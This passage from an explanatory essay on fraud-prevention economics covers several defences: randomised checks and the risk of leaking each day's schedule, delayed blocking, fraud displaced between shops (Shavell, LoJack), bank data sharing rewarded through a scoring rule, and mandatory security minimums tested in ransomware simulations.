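The policy for random checks doesn't have to be secret. In the earlier example with one team of investigators, watching card orders on 40% of days and account logins on 60% held the attacker to $60 per attempt, even if the attacker knew those percentages.

The team has to keep each day's choice secret, because a random schedule that leaks can be worse than a predictable one. An attacker who always found out the choice could hijack accounts on days when the team watched card orders and use stolen cards on days when it watched logins, for an average of $108. If the team watched logins every day, the attacker could make only $100.

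Partial leaks also help the attacker, because learning whether one target is guarded can reveal whether others are. A fraudster who learns that nobody is watching card orders today can infer that the team is watching something else. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies schedules designed to limit this problem. In its simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, the defender lost more when the attacker could choose which target to spy on than when information leaked at random.

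Retries are probably a bigger problem for an online shop. If the shop blocks a certain kind of order 70% of the time, choosing at random for each attempt, a fraudster who tries three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one order through. As before, the shop can prevent this by making one random choice per card instead of per order, though a fraudster with many stolen cards can still try them all.

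Random checks also affect customers who have done nothing unusual. At the earlier figures of $5 for an investigation and $10 for annoying an honest customer, checking 5% of 10,000 honest orders costs $7,500. The checks must prevent at least that much fraud to pay for themselves. Customers may also reasonably object when the shop delays their order but not an identical one from somebody else.

### Waiting before blocking

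A shop can accept a gift-card order but hold back the code for two days. This slows a fraudster who is testing limits, and the stolen card may stop working before the code is released. But waiting alone doesn't reveal much fraud, since only 30% of fraud in the earlier example came to light within two weeks. The shop has to use the two days to investigate, perhaps by contacting the account's owner through an older phone number on file.

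How much a delay bothers customers depends on the product. Few people mind if a shop takes two days to dispatch a sofa, but someone who needs a birthday present this afternoon will buy the gift card elsewhere. The shop can lose fewer sales by delaying only orders above a certain risk score, but fraudsters will then try to learn the cut-off.

A team can also delay its response to a fraudster it has detected. If it closes an account immediately, the fraudster can often guess which action gave it away. If it waits and closes 50 accounts together, the cause is harder to identify. But waiting can be expensive. If the shop loses $30 a day on each account, waiting a week to close all 50 costs $10,500. Delay suits fake accounts whose purchases the shop can quietly restrict. It would be much harder to justify if thieves were using a real customer's account.

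### When protection moves fraud to another firm

A defence that leaves the attacker with no good option at one shop may do nothing to protect other shops. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) models an extreme version of this problem. Several defenders choose what to protect, and the attacker then hits the target with the least total protection. The attack always succeeds, so a defender can only redirect it.

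Suppose two identical shops each block 20% of stolen-card purchases, and an attacker earns $140 per attempt at either. If one shop raises its block rate to 40%, an attempt there pays only $100, so the attacker uses the other shop. The first shop saves $160 per attempt, but the second shop now bears that loss, so total losses don't change. If the second shop also raises its block rate to 40%, the attacker still earns $100 per attempt at either. Stolen cards pay less than the outside option only when both shops block more than 65% of these purchases.

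The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1991 that a precaution's effect on other potential victims depends on whether thieves can see it. Visible protection, such as bars on a window, encourages thieves to choose another house. People may buy too much of it, because part of the owner's benefit comes from shifting theft to neighbours. Hidden protection can't divert thieves, because they don't know who has it, but it makes theft in general less attractive. People may buy too little of it, because most of the benefit goes to others.

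Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack in 1998. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car, and nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one. They found that car theft fell sharply in places where LoJack became available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. Owners who bought the device received less than 10% of its total benefit. The transmitters also led police to workshops that dismantled stolen cars, so LoJack was partly a defence at a choke point.

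The same logic can apply to online shops. Suppose 60% of shops block every stolen-card purchase and the rest block 20%. If fraudsters can tell the shops apart, they go to the weaker ones and earn an average of $140 per attempt. If they can't, they succeed only 32% of the time and earn an average of $44. That is less than the outside option, so the stronger shops' defences also protect the weaker shops.

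Shops would find this kind of protection hard to keep hidden. A car with LoJack looks like any other car, even after thieves have stolen hundreds of them, but a shop that refuses hundreds of stolen cards soon becomes known among fraudsters, who can tell one another to avoid it. Shops could make the protection harder to spot by showing the same message for a fraud block as for an ordinary declined payment. Even so, hidden protection is likely to work better against newcomers than against organised groups that keep records.

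### Sharing data between firms

Firms can reduce displacement by sharing data about fraudsters. If one shop identifies a stolen card, or a device or delivery address used for fraud, other shops can block it before the fraudster tries to use it there. Sharing data about mule accounts is especially useful because stolen money often passes through several banks, and each sees only part of the route.

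Ni and colleagues compared three arrangements on their synthetic data. Seven groups of banks detected laundering separately, pooled their models while understating the risks they saw, or pooled their models and reported those risks honestly. None of the arrangements required banks to share individual transactions.

| Arrangement | Illicit transactions missed | Honest transactions flagged |
|---|---|---|
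| Separate | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Pooled, risks understated | 19.8% | 4.1% |
| Pooled honestly | 10.4% | 5.7% |

Honest sharing halved the laundering that banks missed but doubled the false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 transactions were illicit, the banks would catch about 12 more illicit transactions and wrongly flag nearly 290 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alert. A wrong flag at one bank is an inconvenience, but if every bank copies it, an innocent customer may be unable to open an account anywhere.

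The researchers imposed the understatement by scaling each bank's model down by 20%, but they also explain why banks might choose to understate risk. A bank that reports more suspicions may have to pay for more investigations and reveal information about its customers to competitors, while all the banks share the benefit. In a simulation of this problem, banks that shared nothing achieved 54% of the best possible social welfare. Compulsory sharing raised this only to 56%, and voluntary sharing could make matters worse if competition was intense.

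Their proposed solution rewards banks for accurate early warnings. Once investigators establish whether a transaction was illicit, each bank that estimated its risk receives a score of

1 − (ŷ − y)²

where ŷ is the probability that the bank reported and y is 1 if the transaction was illicit and 0 if it was not. A bank that believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.79 if it says so. If it reports 56% instead, it expects only 0.77. A bank with a high total score would receive benefits such as lower regulatory penalties. With this system, the simulation reached 87% of the best possible welfare.

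The scheme would be harder to run in practice because it works only if the chance that investigators discover the truth doesn't depend on the bank's own report. Investigations often start because a bank reports a suspicion, so a bank that stays silent about a bad customer may never get a poor score.

### Requiring a minimum level of protection

Regulators can also require every firm to meet a minimum standard. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, USENIX Security 2025) simulates this for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The question of how firms affect one another is similar in fraud.

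The simulation begins with 5,000 companies and 50 criminal groups. In each round, each company spends money on security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever minimizes its own expected loss. A company that spends 1% of its wealth on security stops about 28% of attacks at first, and further spending has diminishing returns. Criminals need money to attack, so each successful ransom helps pay for more attacks.

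When companies made their own decisions, they eventually lost everything in all 100 runs. Most decided early that security wasn't worth its cost. Criminals grew rich by attacking them and could then afford to attack better-protected companies.

Requiring companies to spend at least 1% of their wealth on security in each round reduced the number of successful attacks, but criminals could still find enough weak targets to survive, and companies gradually spent most of their wealth on security. With a 2% minimum, the defences soon stopped more than 70% of attacks, before the criminals had accumulated much money, and attacks ceased. The companies spent less in total than under the 1% rule because the attacks ended so quickly. Minimums above 2% also stopped the attacks, but wasted money.

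This result supports the general idea of a minimum more than the specific figure of 2%. It assumes a particular relationship between spending and protection, and that companies can lose wealth but not create it. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% a round, companies prospered even though their defences fell to nothing. They acknowledge that the model isn't a realistic forecast and warn against drawing strong conclusions from the version with growth.

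The criminals in the simulation also choose victims at random and know only the average level of protection, so each company's spending helps to deter attacks on the others, as with LoJack. Fraudsters who can identify weak shops would concentrate on them. A minimum standard might then matter even more, because it would better protect the shops they were most likely to attack.

A minimum standard that covers only some attacks can still leave fraudsters a profitable alternative. Suppose every shop had to block enough stolen-card purchases and account takeovers to make both unprofitable, but the standard didn't cover refunds. Refund fraud would still pay $80 per attempt everywhere, so fraudsters who had used the other two attacks would have good reason to switch to it.
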